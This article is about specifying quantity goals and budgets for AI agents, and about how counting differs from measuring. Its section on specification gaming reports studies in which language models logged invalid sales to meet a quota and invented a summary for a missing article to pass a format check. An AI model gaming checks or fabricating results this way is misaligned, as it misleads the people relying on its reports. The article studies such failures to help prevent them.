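# Specifying quantity-based objectives and resource limits for AI agents

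## Goals and limits that mention an amount

People often give AI agents instructions that mention an amount. The amount may be part of a goal, as when a manager asks a scheduling program to book 20 interviews, or a limit on resources, as when an engineer lets a coding program spend no more than $50 on computing time. The number specifies only part of what the person has in mind, and somebody has to settle the rest before a machine can act on the instruction. This problem belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, but it draws on older work in decision theory and on the meaning of number words.

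The instruction "make 1,000 paperclips using at most 1 kg of wire" contains a target and a resource limit. The target is an amount that the agent should bring about, here 1,000 clips. The resource limit, or budget, is an upper bound on how much of something the agent may use, here 1 kg of wire. If each clip weighs 1 g, a kilogram of wire makes exactly 1,000 clips when none is wasted, so a single spoiled clip puts the target out of reach.

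The standard example in this field is a thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips. Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on a discussion site for alignment research, traces it to a mailing-list post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to the entry, paperclips suited his purpose because nobody is likely to build a machine devoted to them and because, unlike curing cancer, they stir little emotion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the example in a 2003 paper. The machine has no target or budget and makes as many paperclips as it can, eventually turning the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Adding a target number and a resource limit seems like the obvious way to prevent this.

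### Agents, objectives and expected utility

In their 2023 textbook on artificial intelligence, David Poole and Alan Mackworth define an agent as something that couples perception, reasoning and acting. Their section *1.3 Agents Situated in Environments* counts even a thermostat as an agent, since it senses the temperature, switches the heater on or off, and so has an embedded preference for a comfortable room. An agent's preferences are often its designer's, but some agents can also take on new goals while they run, as a general-purpose machine does when it receives the paperclip order.

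An objective is a formal rule that scores outcomes and that the agent pursues. When the rule gives each outcome a number, it is a utility function. An agent seldom knows for certain what its actions will lead to, so it also needs a way to get from scores for outcomes to scores for actions. The standard way is to take an average, weighted by probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the expected utility of an act A as

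EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. An expected-utility maximizer, or maximizer for short, picks the action for which this sum is highest.

Suppose the paperclip agent has two plans for its kilogram of wire. The fast plan has an 80% chance of yielding 1,000 clips and a 20% chance of a jam that ruins half the wire and leaves 500. The careful plan spends 50 g on test bends and then yields 950 clips for certain. If utility is simply the number of clips, the sums are

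EU(fast) = 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 500 = 900

EU(careful) = 1 × 950 = 950

and the maximizer chooses the careful plan. If utility is 1 for a full 1,000 clips and 0 for anything less, the sums are

EU(fast) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

EU(careful) = 1 × 0 = 0

and it chooses the fast one. Both utility functions are fair renderings of the order. A shopkeeper who sells clips singly would want the first, and a supplier whose customer pays only for complete boxes of 1,000 would want the second.

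Ranking the outcomes is not enough either. In the encyclopedia's example, a walker must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. The best outcome is being dry and unencumbered, followed by being dry with an umbrella, then being wet. If their utilities are 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 compared with 4. If they are 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4. The right choice therefore depends on how much better one outcome is than another, and instructions in ordinary English rarely include any hint of that.

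### The five parts of a quantity instruction

Writing a utility function for the paperclip order requires first specifying five things: what is being counted, the unit, how the amount must relate to the stated number (such as at least, at most or exactly), the scope, and what happens if the order isn't met.

The kind of thing to be counted is harder to specify than it seems, as Petersen (2016) shows in *Superintelligence as superethical*. He asks whether paperclips include staples, C-clamps, clips 20 nanometres long that could hold nothing a person would call paper, clips so flimsy that they snap at the first use, or clips in a computer simulation. A programmer could settle some of these cases in advance, but many more would remain. Providing a sample clip and asking for "things like this" does not help much, because somebody still has to say how the copies must resemble it. Petersen also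 notes that a machine that maximizes paperclips becomes considerably less threatening if an object counts as a paperclip only when it has a fair chance of being useful, because the machine then needs to leave some paper and some people.

The unit is the amount that each increase of one represents. For clips the natural unit is the single clip, but it could be a box or a kilogram. Sometimes the number could be either a count or a measure: "two glasses of water" can mean two filled glasses or the amount of water that would fill them. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, a wiki entry on a discussion site about rationality and AI, uses a less natural unit. It defines a maximizer whose utility is proportional to the number of clips multiplied by the seconds that each clip lasts, so one clip that lasts 1,000 seconds is worth as much as 1,000 clips that last one second each.

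A goal or limit that mentions an amount can mean "exactly", "at least" or "at most" that amount. The wording makes clear which one applies to the wire limit but not to the target, so 1,003 clips might be a success, a small nuisance or a breach of contract.

The scope of a target or limit is where and when it applies and whose activity counts. An entry on the Alignment Forum uses "task" only for a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible within a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task, because it covers every paperclip anywhere, now and in the future. "Make 1,000 paperclips" is narrower but specifies no deadline or location. It is also unclear whether paperclips from a subcontractor's workshop count towards the target, and whether the subcontractor's wire counts against the kilogram limit.

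The question of who did the work comes up in tests of current systems. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) gave language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, the job of recording confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter. There were too few valid sales to meet the model's quota. The model's emails contained other sales it could log, including one that belonged to another person and one with too large a discount. The recording tool counted these invalid sales toward the total too. Averaged across the models, the rate of cheating in this setting was among the highest of the settings tested.

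A goal that mentions an amount needs a clause covering shortfalls, because some orders turn out to be impossible to fill. Poole and Mackworth, in the section *1.6 Designing Agents*, advise the designer to ask whether it matters if some of the requested items are missing or if there are extra ones. They add that the gaps in a task description "cannot be filled in arbitrarily". For example, a robot that must take all the trash to the garbage can could guarantee success by taking everything in the building, which nobody wants. A designer can also specify how much certainty is enough, for instance by requiring that the robot be 80% sure it has picked up three items of trash.

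Some evidence suggests that telling a model what to do when it cannot meet a target changes its behaviour. In another test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a model had to complete a set of tasks, one of which arrived as an empty file. A program checked only that every task had an answer in the right format, and some models invented a summary of the missing article. When the researchers added an instruction to skip any task the model could not solve, the rate of invented summaries fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model. The same kind of instruction worked less well in coding tests, where one check was deliberately wrong and the model could pass every check only by matching it.

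### Amounts produced, used and changed

The paperclip order specifies an amount to produce and an amount that the agent may use, but it does not limit the amount of change that nobody requested. An agent could stay within its kilogram of wire and still run up an enormous electricity bill or leave the workshop floor covered in oil. Electricity is a resource missing from the order's limits, whereas the oil is a side effect that a longer list of budgets would not cover unless the person writing it had thought of oil.

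The trash robot in Poole and Mackworth's textbook illustrates all three quantities. The proportion of the trash that reaches the garbage can is what the robot produces, the distance it travels is what it uses, and the things it throws out that were never trash are unrequested change. The textbook treats the distance as something to trade off against the trash removed, and it penalizes wrongly discarding an object. Unrequested change is the hardest of the three to quantify because it has no single unit and somebody must first say what the world would have been like otherwise. Researchers have proposed formulas for quantifying it, known as impact measures.

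### Three basic forms of objective

Write n for the number of clips and w for the grams of wire used. The simplest objective is a score that rises with the amount:

U = n

If an agent earns one point for each paperclip it makes, no number of paperclips is enough, because making another always adds a point. The original paperclip thought experiment uses this kind of rule.

The second form gives a score of 1 for meeting the target and 0 for missing it:

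U = 1 if n ≥ 1,000, and U = 0 otherwise

For "exactly 1,000", the condition becomes n = 1,000. The maximum score is 1, so the 1,001st clip brings no reward in itself. But an agent may still not treat the goal as finished, because a maximizer can keep raising the probability that it has succeeded, as Bostrom argues about a machine told to make one million paperclips.

The third form attaches a restriction on w to either of the first two. One way is a bound, which leaves the score alone and rules out any plan that breaks the limit:

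maximize U, subject to w ≤ 1,000

The other way is a penalty, which subtracts something in proportion to the amount used:

maximize U − λw

A designer can limit an agent to one kilogram of wire, or subtract λ (lambda) points from its score for each gram it uses. These can lead to quite different behaviour, though engineers often treat them as interchangeable. Suppose the agent scores one point per paperclip and each clip takes a gram of wire. With the penalty, each clip adds 1 − λ to the total. If λ is below 1, the agent keeps making clips for as long as it can find wire. If λ is above 1, it makes none. No value of λ singles out 1,000 clips as the best total, as the limit does.

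People who train neural networks know this difference. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, describes the fixed penalty as a surrogate for the bounded problem and recommends solving that problem directly, for example with penalty weights that adapt during training. The paper is about training, not instructions to agents, but the arithmetic of the paperclip case supports its warning about fixed penalties.

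Penalties remain attractive when nobody knows what limit to set, and unrequested change is the obvious example. *LCO* (2026), a paper on safer language-model agents, uses a penalty in its rule that the agent should choose, at each step, the available action a that maximizes r − e, where r is the action's contribution to the stated objective and e measures its potential side effects. Whoever defines the scales for r and e determines how much progress on the objective offsets a given side effect.

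### Agents that search over many plans

A person in a workshop who received the paperclip order would fill in most of the missing details without noticing. They would bend the wire they had been handed, aim for ordinary clips and report back if the wire ran out. An agent that searches over many plans can reach the same number in ways the person who wrote the order never considered. It might make 1,000 clips of half a gram each, collect old clips and bend them again, or persuade a neighbouring machine to use its own kilogram of wire. Each of these plans satisfies some reading of the order, and some may be welcome. But the person who wrote the order did not choose among them, so the agent will choose by score.

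*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models this worry mathematically. A designer's preferences over outcomes are too complex to write down in full, so the agent receives a simpler objective, such as the number of automatic checks that a piece of software passes. The agent knows its environment and picks the plan that scores best on that objective. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, almost any fixed objective of this kind leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophic outcomes unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about those preferences. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe and an agent with the right degree of limited ability produces good results, so the harm comes from skill at finding plans. The theorem concerns an idealized agent and does not establish how closely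 any real task meets its conditions.

Existing systems fall well short of that ideal, but they showed a milder version of the same behavior in experiments by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues. The researchers tested leading models released in 2025, and all of them exploited gaps in their instructions at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. In four pairs of openly available models, the version with additional reinforcement learning for reasoning (training that rewards a model for reaching correct answers) did so 32% to 170% more often than its predecessor. In the sales test, naming the forbidden moves reduced cheating almost to nothing. The researchers caution that they knew which moves to name because they had built the test, and that people who deploy agents in real work would probably not know every possible exploit.

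## How counting differs from measuring

To check the order for 1,000 paperclips from at most 1 kg of wire, people count the clips and weigh the wire. Philosophers and linguists disagree about whether counting is a kind of measuring or a different operation. For anyone writing an objective, the answer determines whether a total such as 999.5 clips makes sense and how much a part of a clip is worth.

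*Counting, measuring, and the fractional cardinalities puzzle* (Snyder, 2020) calls the view that counting differs from measuring the "Traditional View". It traces this view to the German logician Gottlob Frege, who argued in 1903 that the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) and the real numbers (which include every fraction and decimal) belong to separate domains. His reason was that people use natural numbers to answer "how many?" and real numbers to answer questions about magnitude. *Splitting atoms in natural language* (Haida and Trinh, 2021) says he even wrote the natural number two and the real number two with different signs.

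Snyder quotes the linguist Susan Rothstein's description of counting and measuring. To count three apples, a person picks out distinct apples and pairs them with the numbers one, two and three. To measure three kilos of apples, a person gives the whole heap a value on a scale of weight. The heap could be 15 apples of 200 g each or 12 of 250 g.

Counting and measuring produce scales with different structures. The scale of counts is discrete, so no count lies between two apples and three apples. The scale of weight is dense, which means there is always another value between any two. For example, 2.5 kg lies between 2 and 3 kg, 2.25 kg lies between 2 and 2.5 kg, and so on.

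### Cardinality and measure functions

A cardinality function, written #, takes a collection and returns the number of distinct things in it. A measure function, written μ (mu), takes a quantity of stuff and returns its ratio to a unit. Snyder uses them to define two phrases, which in set notation are

two oranges = {x : *orange(x) ∧ #(x) = 2}

two ounces of water = {x : water(x) ∧ μ_oz,vol(x) = 2}

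The braces collect every x that meets the condition after the colon, and ∧ means "and". x can be one thing or several things taken together. The star extends "orange" to groups, so *orange(x) is true of a single orange or a group made up only of oranges. The condition #(x) = 2 requires x to have exactly two atoms. An atom is something the noun applies to that has no smaller part the noun also applies to. If oranges a, b and c are on a table, "two oranges" is true of a with b, a with c, and b with c.

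In the definition for water, the subscripts on μ specify the unit, an ounce, and the dimension, volume. Two ounces of water have the value 2. Half of that quantity is still water and has the value 1, and a tenth of it has the value 0.2. An orange contains no smaller oranges, so each one is an atom that adds exactly 1 to the count, and the count is always a whole number.

Snyder doubts some linguists' proposal that people who say "two ounces" are also counting, with ounces as the atoms. Someone pointing at two grains of rice can say "Both of the grains are for the experiment", but "Both of the ounces are for the experiment" sounds odd from someone pointing at a bowl that holds two ounces. It is also hard to see how anyone could reach 2.38 ounces by counting indivisible things.

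In the paperclip objectives, n is a value of # and w is a value of μ with the gram as its unit.

### Two glasses of water in the soup

The grammar of an instruction does not always show whether to count or measure. Rothstein (2016) argues in *Counting and Measuring* that "two glasses of wine" has two interpretations with different structures. "Glasses" refers to glasses related to wine in some way, normally by containing it, when people use the phrase to count, but works like "litres" when they use it to measure.

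Snyder illustrates the ambiguity with the sentence "Mary put two glasses of water in the soup". On the individuating reading, Mary fills two glasses with water and stands them in boiling soup to heat the water for coffee. On the measure reading, she follows a recipe that calls for two glassfuls and pours the water into the soup straight from the tap.

Suppose somebody gives a kitchen robot this job. An objective for the individuating reading is

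U_count = 1 if #(water-filled glasses in the soup) = 2, and U_count = 0 otherwise

and an objective for the measure reading is

U_volume = 1 if μ_glass,vol(water added to the soup) = 2, and U_volume = 0 otherwise

If an ordinary glass holds 250 ml, the volume objective is 500 ml. No real pour comes to exactly 500 ml, because the scale is dense. A usable volume objective would therefore have to accept a range, such as 490 to 510 ml, while a count of glasses needs no margin.

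A robot that stands two small glasses in the soup, each filled with 125 ml of water, satisfies the count objective but fails the volume objective, because the glasses together hold only one ordinary glassful (250 ml). A robot that pours in 500 ml from the tap adds the right volume but leaves no glasses in the pot, so it satisfies only the volume objective. Two ordinary glasses of water standing in the soup satisfy the count objective, but whether they satisfy the volume objective depends on whether water that stays inside a glass counts as added to the soup. A designer who chooses the measure reading still has to define this.

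Some English words and constructions force either the counting or the measuring reading. *How To Count 2½ Oranges* (Snyder and Barlew, 2019) builds on Rothstein's work to develop several tests. The ending "-ful" and the word "worth" select the measuring reading, so a cook can say "four glassfuls" of water poured into soup but not of four glasses standing in it. Somebody pointing at the pot can say "Those are four glasses of water" only if there are glasses in it. The words "number" and "amount" also separate the readings. If Mary and John each stand four glasses of water in their soup and John's are half the size, the number of glasses is the same but the amount of water is not. If John uses eight of his small glasses, he has the same amount of water as Mary but twice the number of glasses.

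The same ambiguity affects ordinary nouns. In Snyder and Barlew's example, "There are four oranges in the punch" could describe whole fruit dropped in as decoration or four oranges' worth of pulp poured from a carton. They also imagine recycling plant workers who empty boxes of shredded tyres and call one of the piles "four boxes of tires". A scrap dealer who asks for 1,000 paperclips might also accept the same weight of broken ones.

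Knowing the speaker's purpose does not always settle whether they mean a number or an amount. In one of Snyder's cases, John and Mary are both making punch, where people would naturally talk about amounts. Each blends five oranges, and Mary's are half the size of John's. John says that he used five oranges, and Mary replies that she put "that many oranges" in hers too. Her reply can be true even though her punch contains half as much orange, because they started with the same number of oranges.

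Experimental evidence suggests that wording strongly affects whether people count or measure. Snyder cites work from 2017 in which Gregory Scontras and colleagues asked people to judge quantities. Participants counted objects when the question used a plural noun and judged by volume when it used a noun for a substance. When the wording left the choice open, they relied on whether the material looked like separate objects or a substance.

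### Salmon's two and a half oranges

Fractions are a harder problem for the Traditional View. In *Wholes, Parts, and Numbers*, Salmon (1997) starts with three whole oranges on a table. He cuts one in half and eats one of the halves. Any schoolchild would say that two and a half oranges remain on the table.

The class of oranges on the table has three members if the remaining half is an orange and two if it isn't, so the cardinality function cannot return two and a half. Salmon then imagines eating half of the remaining half. A quarter of an orange is surely not an orange, so the class now has two members, yet the natural answer to how many oranges are on the table is two and a quarter.

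Standard logic leaves no room between two and three either. Let Fx mean that x is an orange on the table. The usual way to write "there are exactly two oranges on the table" is

∃x∃y[Fx ∧ Fy ∧ x ≠ y ∧ ∀z(Fz → (z = x ∨ z = y))]

In words, there are two different oranges on the table, and any orange on the table is one of them. No formula of this sort expresses two and a half. Salmon came across the puzzle while teaching logic at Princeton, when a student asked why "at least two but not at least three" had to mean exactly two and couldn't mean two and a half. Logicians can prove that it means exactly two, but Salmon decided the student's confusion was reasonable.

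Salmon rejects one solution, that the question is really about how much orange there is, because people give the same answer when told to ignore the amount and say how many. They also don't normally let size affect a count. A yard with one pumpkin weighing a few ounces and another weighing 600 pounds contains two pumpkins.

Another option is to treat "two and a half oranges" as short for "two oranges and one orange-half". Salmon objects that this includes the claim that there are exactly two oranges, which someone who says "two and a half" means to reject. The translation also fits badly with arithmetic, because two and a half equals five halves, but nobody would find five orange-halves on the table.

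### What a part adds to the total

Salmon's preferred solution is that numbers belong to things taken together, relative to the property by which someone counts them. If we count oranges, the two whole ones count as 1 each and the half counts as ½, for a total of 2½. If we count detached pieces of orange, each of the three counts as 1, for a total of 3. If we count whole oranges, the half counts as 0 and the total is 2.

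Salmon accepts an odd consequence of this. If a half orange is not an orange, "orange on the table" and "whole orange on the table" apply to the same two objects. Yet on Salmon's view there are exactly two whole oranges on the table but not exactly two oranges. A program with only a list of the objects that are oranges could not work out Salmon's total, because it would also need to know which parts to include and how much each adds.

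The linguist Manfred Krifka had published a formula with similar results in 1989. He took as his model languages in which a number needs a unit word before the noun, much as English speakers say "three sheets of paper". On his analysis, "orange" refers to orange-stuff and has a unit built into its meaning:

2½ oranges = {x : orange(x) ∧ NU(orange)(x) = 2.5}

NU stands for "natural unit", and the function gives the ratio of the stuff in x to one typical orange. The formula has the same structure as the definition of "two ounces of water", so on this view counting oranges is a way of measuring them.

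Liebesman (2016), in *Counting as a Type of Measuring*, explicitly defends that conclusion. He argues that when two and a half bagels are on a table, it is false that there are exactly two, and that a theory of counting has to explain why. *Counting Partial Objects*, an Oxford philosophy thesis by von Götz, reconstructs Liebesman's counting function as adding the number of whole items to the fractional values of the partial ones, as long as the fractions total less than 1. Two and a half bagels therefore come to 2 + 0.5. In a later paper, Liebesman explains that he needs only some uses of sentences like "there are exactly two bagels on the table" to be sensitive to parts, and that other uses may ignore them.

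Von Götz shows that the condition on fractions is too strict. If a plate holds three top halves of oranges, we naturally say it holds one and a half oranges, but Liebesman's function gives no value because the halves total more than one. Strangely, Liebesman's rule also gives 99/100 of an orange a count but gives none once somebody adds another 2/100.

Her other examples are evidence against any rule that only adds fractions, including Krifka's. Three front halves of cars don't sound like one and a half cars, but two front halves and a back half do. She proposes that people can count pieces as Ps when they can mentally merge them into things sufficiently like whole Ps, with at most one partial P left over. Two orange tops together look enough like an orange, but two car fronts together don't look much like a car.

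Haida and Trinh restrict the addition differently. Their function gives 1 for each complete novel and adds a fraction for a remaining part only if that part comes from a single novel. A reader who finishes *The Brothers Karamazov*, *Crime and Punishment* and half of *Demons* has read 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 novels. The function gives no total for half of a Dostoyevsky novel and a quarter of a Tolstoy novel, so someone who read those two parts can deny having read 0.75 Russian novels. Under Krifka's function, that denial would be a contradiction. Haida and Trinh concede that pieces of different oranges do seem to add up, and suggest this is because people more easily think of orange as a substance.

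Snyder and Barlew keep the traditional account of counting and argue that "two and a half oranges" is ambiguous in the same way as "two glasses of water". The measure reading gives a ratio. In their example, John's diet requires 2½ oranges a day, so he orders a smoothie at a shop that uses prepackaged pulp. The smoothie can contain 2½ oranges' worth of orange without containing any oranges. The individuating reading describes two whole oranges and one half, which people count separately, so strictly speaking there are only two oranges on Salmon's table, along with half of another.

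This revives the translation that Salmon had rejected because it splits up "two and a half". Snyder and Barlew answer that English "and" often works this way. In "There are large and small apples on the table", the two adjectives describe different apples. They suggest that "two" and "a half" divide up the fruit in the same way. They also object that Krifka's theory cannot explain why "Those are 2½ oranges" sounds right at the table and wrong at the smoothie shop, because it uses a typical orange as its unit in both cases.

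Von Götz doubts that the ambiguity explains enough. Snyder and Barlew would need a measure reading to get one and a half oranges from three orange tops, and an individuating reading to explain why three bagel bottoms don't sound like one and a half bagels. But replacing one of the bagel bottoms with a top makes "one and a half bagels" acceptable again, and she sees no reason why that swap should change the type of reading.

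The proposals diverge further if a half from a fourth orange joins the fruit on Salmon's table:

| Rule | Two oranges and one half | Two oranges and two halves of different oranges |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the class, if halves are not oranges | 2 | 2 |
| Salmon | 2½ | 3, though he is uneasy about it |
| Krifka's natural unit | 2½ | 3 |
| Liebesman | 2½ | no value |
| Snyder and Barlew, individuating reading | 2 oranges and 1 half | 2 oranges and 2 halves |
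| Snyder and Barlew, measure reading | 2½ oranges' worth | 3 oranges' worth |

None of these rules fits every example, but several independent tests separate the two readings, so the evidence that both exist is strong. A designer has an easier task than a linguist, because an objective doesn't have to match everything English speakers say. Somebody ordering fruit for juice can use the measure reading, and somebody ordering one orange for each child at a party can give halves no value. The designer still has to decide which objects are whole enough to count.

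### Are all scales dense?

The linguists Danny Fox and Martin Hackl reject the Traditional View for a different reason. They argue that every scale in natural language is dense, including the one people use for counting. As Snyder presents it, their main argument is based on a contrast between two remarks. "John has very few children. He only has three" sounds fine, but "John has very few children. He only has more than three" sounds wrong.

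The explanation depends on what "only" excludes. If the scale has whole steps, the next claim up from "more than three" is "more than four". Excluding that leaves John with exactly four children, so the odd remark should be an acceptable way to say he has four. If the scale is dense, "only" also excludes "more than 3.5", "more than 3.1", "more than 3.01" and so on for every number above three. The remark then can't be true, because any number greater than three is also greater than some other number above three. Fox and Hackl conclude that the remark sounds wrong because the scale is dense.

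Haida and Trinh point out that density alone is not enough for this argument, which needs the stronger condition that the scale has no gaps. If we remove every number above 3 up to and including 4 from the positive fractions, the remaining scale is still dense, because another value always lies between any two that are left. But "only more than three" would now exclude only values above 4, so John could have four children after all.

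Snyder replies to a different, more direct argument for dense scales. The answer to "How many ounces of water are in the beaker?" can be 2.38. If answers to "how many" always give cardinalities, then some cardinalities are fractions and the scale of counts must have room for them. Snyder denies that "how many" always asks for a cardinality. Suppose Mary pours five ordinary glasses of water into her soup and John pours ten glasses half that size into his. The sentence "Mary put as many glasses of water in her soup as John did" is true on the measure reading. If they put the glasses themselves in the pots instead, the same sentence is false. "Many" therefore compares volumes in the first case and numbers of glasses in the second, and 2.38 ounces is a volume rather than a cardinality.

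Snyder also explains how listeners might select the right comparison, drawing on work by Alexis Wellwood. The measure has to grow as the thing grows, which rules out temperature, since adding water to a puddle doesn't necessarily make it hotter. People normally compare by number when the noun describes things that come in discrete units, as "coffees" does, and by volume or weight when it describes a substance, as "coffee" does.

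This defends the Traditional View against the argument from fractions, but Snyder says he has not answered Fox and Hackl's arguments. Balcerak Jackson and Penka (2017), in *Number word constructions, degree semantics and the metaphysics of degrees*, use the universal density thesis but note that it is not yet the consensus among linguists who work on degrees. The dispute has little effect on a count in an objective, because a box of whole paperclips will never contain 3.5 of them, even if the scale behind the word "three" includes 3.5.

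### What changes with the unit

A measure function needs a unit, which somebody has to choose. The wire in the paperclip order weighs 1 kg, 1,000 g or about 2.2 pounds, and none of these is more correct than the others. Measurement theory, the mathematical study of how numbers represent quantities, classifies scales by how far someone can change the numbers without misrepresenting the facts. Sassoon's *Measurement theory in linguistics* applies the theory's four types of scale to unit names such as "pound" and adjectives such as "tall" and "happy", to explain why phrases like "two metres" go with some adjectives and not others.

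The table compares three common types of scale with counting:

| Scale | Change that keeps the facts intact | Statement that survives | Statement that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, such as places in a race | any change that keeps the order | Ann finished ahead of Ben | Ann's number is half of Ben's |
| Interval, such as degrees Celsius | multiply by a positive number and add a constant | today's rise was twice yesterday's | today is twice as warm as yesterday |
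| Ratio, such as weight | multiply by a positive number | the coil weighs twice as much as the spool | the coil's number is above 500 |
| Count, such as paperclips | none | the box holds 1,000 clips | |

The type of scale determines whether ratios are meaningful. A day at 20°C is not twice as warm as one at 10°C, because the ratio changes with the unit. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68 and 50. Weights keep their ratios in any unit, so a 2 kg coil is twice as heavy as a 1 kg spool whether they are weighed in grams or pounds.

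A count has no arbitrary unit once the kind of thing to be counted is fixed. One paperclip has the value 1, and rescaling that to 2 would no longer give the number of clips. A supplier who reports 1,000 clips as 83⅓ dozen has divided the number of clips by 12. The choice of kind is still arbitrary. For example, 1,000 clips packed in hundreds are also ten boxes, and Salmon's two and a half oranges are also three pieces of fruit.

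The utilities in an expected-utility calculation, like temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, have an arbitrary zero and unit. In the umbrella example, doubling each utility and adding 1 changes 10, 5 and 0 to 21, 11 and 1. Taking the umbrella still has the higher expected utility, but by 11 to 9 instead of 5 to 4. The ratios between utilities change, so "twice as good" has no fixed meaning on this scale.

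Improvised units such as the glassful carry an extra risk because their size depends on which glass the speaker has in mind. A robot that assumes a glass holds 250 ml will add too much water if the cook's glasses hold 200 ml.

Standard units can also cause trouble when an objective combines different quantities. Under the penalty form U = n − λw, with λ at 0.5 points per gram, an agent that makes 1,000 clips from 1,000 g of wire scores 1,000 − 500 = 500. If an engineer switches the log from grams to kilograms but forgets to change λ, the same work scores 1,000 − 0.5 = 999.5, and the penalty almost disappears. Keeping the objective the same requires raising λ to 500 points per kilogram. A fixed limit of 1,000 g also has to be converted, to 1 kg, but the number of clips stays at 1,000 whatever unit the log uses for wire.

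## What counts as one unit

Counting paperclips requires a concept that marks where one thing ends and the next begins, though the count stays the same whether the shop weighs its wire in grams or pounds. Nobody can answer "How many are on the table?" without knowing what to count. Frege concluded that a number belongs to a concept, not to the material by itself. The philosopher Martin Lipman gives the example of a deck of cards, where the same portion of reality is one deck and 52 cards. The deck is not a 53rd thing, and a cashier who charges for the cards cannot also charge for the deck.

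Koslicki (1997), in *Isolation and non-arbitrary division*, discusses two conditions that Frege set for a concept to be usable for counting. Isolation requires the concept to mark off definitely whatever falls under it. Non-arbitrary division requires that a unit can't be cut up in any way one likes to get more units of the same kind. "Paperclip" meets the second condition, because cutting a clip in half does not make two clips. "Steel" fails it. "Piece of wire" also fails, although it seems suitable for counting, because cutting one piece makes two. An agent that earned a point for each piece of wire could repeatedly double its score by cutting every piece in half.

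The concept also settles whether copies count. Lewis (1999) points out in *Many, but almost one* that Monday's and Tuesday's editions of the Melbourne *Age* are the same newspaper but different issues, while two copies of Monday's edition are the same issue. This matters most when an agent produces information. A teacher who asks for 20 exam questions wants 20 different ones, but one question pasted 20 times would satisfy a rule that counts lines of text. A customer who orders 1,000 paperclips, by contrast, is happy with 1,000 copies of one design.

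### One rusty clip or 1,024

Even a good counting concept leaves the edges of each thing vague. Peter Unger called this "the problem of the many" in 1980. In Lewis's version, the droplets at the edge of a cloud thin out gradually, so many slightly different collections of droplets have an equal claim to be the cloud. If they are all clouds, there are many clouds in the sky, and if none of them is, there are no clouds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* explains that the same problem arises for almost every kind of object people normally think about.

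Lewis also uses Peter Geach's example of a cat called Tibbles. Tibbles is shedding, and 1,000 of her hairs are so loose that they are neither definitely part of her nor definitely not. Tibbles with all the loose hairs is one candidate for being the cat, and leaving out a different single hair each time gives 1,000 more, so there seem to be 1,001 cats on the mat. If any combination of loose hairs can be left out, there are 2^1,000 candidates, a number with 302 digits.

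Another of Lewis's examples, a rusty nail, is close to a steel paperclip. Suppose a clip has ten flecks of rust that may or may not still belong to it. There are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to include or leave out the flecks. If a scoring program counted each of the resulting collections as a clip, one rusty clip would be enough to fill the order for 1,000. Unger's own solution was to deny that clouds and most other ordinary objects exist, which would mean the agent could never score.

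Lewis offers two solutions. The first is that nobody has decided exactly which hairs the word "cat" covers, but every acceptable way of making the word exact picks out one candidate and rejects the rest. "There is one cat on the mat" is therefore true under all of them, so people can say it without choosing one.

The second solution accepts that all the candidates are cats and changes the method of counting. Logicians normally count by identity, so x and y are two cats unless they are the very same cat. Lewis suggests that people often count by almost-identity instead. "There is one cat on the mat" then means that

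there is a cat x on the mat, and any cat y that is also there is almost identical to x.

Two things are almost identical when they share nearly all their parts. Lewis compares counting such things to answering an infirm man who asks how many roads he must cross. If two roads merge where he crosses, the useful answer is one.

Almost-identity is awkward to program because, as Lewis notes, many small steps can lead from one thing to something entirely separate. For example, a 10 cm stretch of a long wire shares 99% of its length with the stretch that starts 1 mm further along, but after 100 such steps, the new stretch has nothing in common with the first. A program that merged any two stretches with 99% in common would therefore merge the whole wire into one unit.

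Counting almost identical candidates as one also fails when the candidates differ too much. In Lewis's example, Fred has one house, but it is unclear whether the attached garage is part of it. The house with the garage and the house without it are not almost identical, so Lewis uses his first solution here and recommends combining both solutions.

Dan López de Sa's *Lewis vs Lewis on the problem of the many* (2014) uses another of Lewis's examples. Drawing both diagonals of a square makes four small triangles and four large ones, each made of two small ones. Someone who says there are four triangles means four that don't overlap. This rule works for Fred's house as well as the cat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, people sometimes count overlapping things separately, such as three routes to the office that all start down the same driveway. The entry also reports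 C. S. Sutton's answer, which is to consider what things do as well as what they share, so that neighbouring townhouses count separately despite a common wall.

A designer can adopt the rule against overlap for paperclips by defining the count as the size of the largest set of clips in which no two share any wire. The rusty clip then scores 1. The rule does not specify whether clips must be detached from each other. An agent could bend one long wire into a row of 1,000 clip shapes without cutting it, and no two shapes would share any wire.

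### Liebesman's doubts about counting by identity

Liebesman argued in 2015 that people never count by identity. According to *Counting by Identity* (2016), a reply, he generalized from sentences with fractions, such as those about half-oranges, and from measurement sentences that supposedly have a counting reading. The reply denies that measurement sentences have such a reading, so the claim that people count by identity doesn't apply to them. It then uses his measurement data against his argument from fractions.

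In 2020 Liebesman attributed the restriction to the noun instead of to counting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his idea with Yves Klein's painting *Blue Monochrome*. The painting contains blue and ultramarine, which are different colours, yet people would say it has one colour. "Colour" has a narrow interpretation there that excludes overlapping cases, but a wide one in "every shade of a colour is a colour", where it includes both blue and ultramarine. Liebesman thinks that the interpretation of "cloud" shifts in the same way, so the claims behind the problem of the many only seem to conflict.

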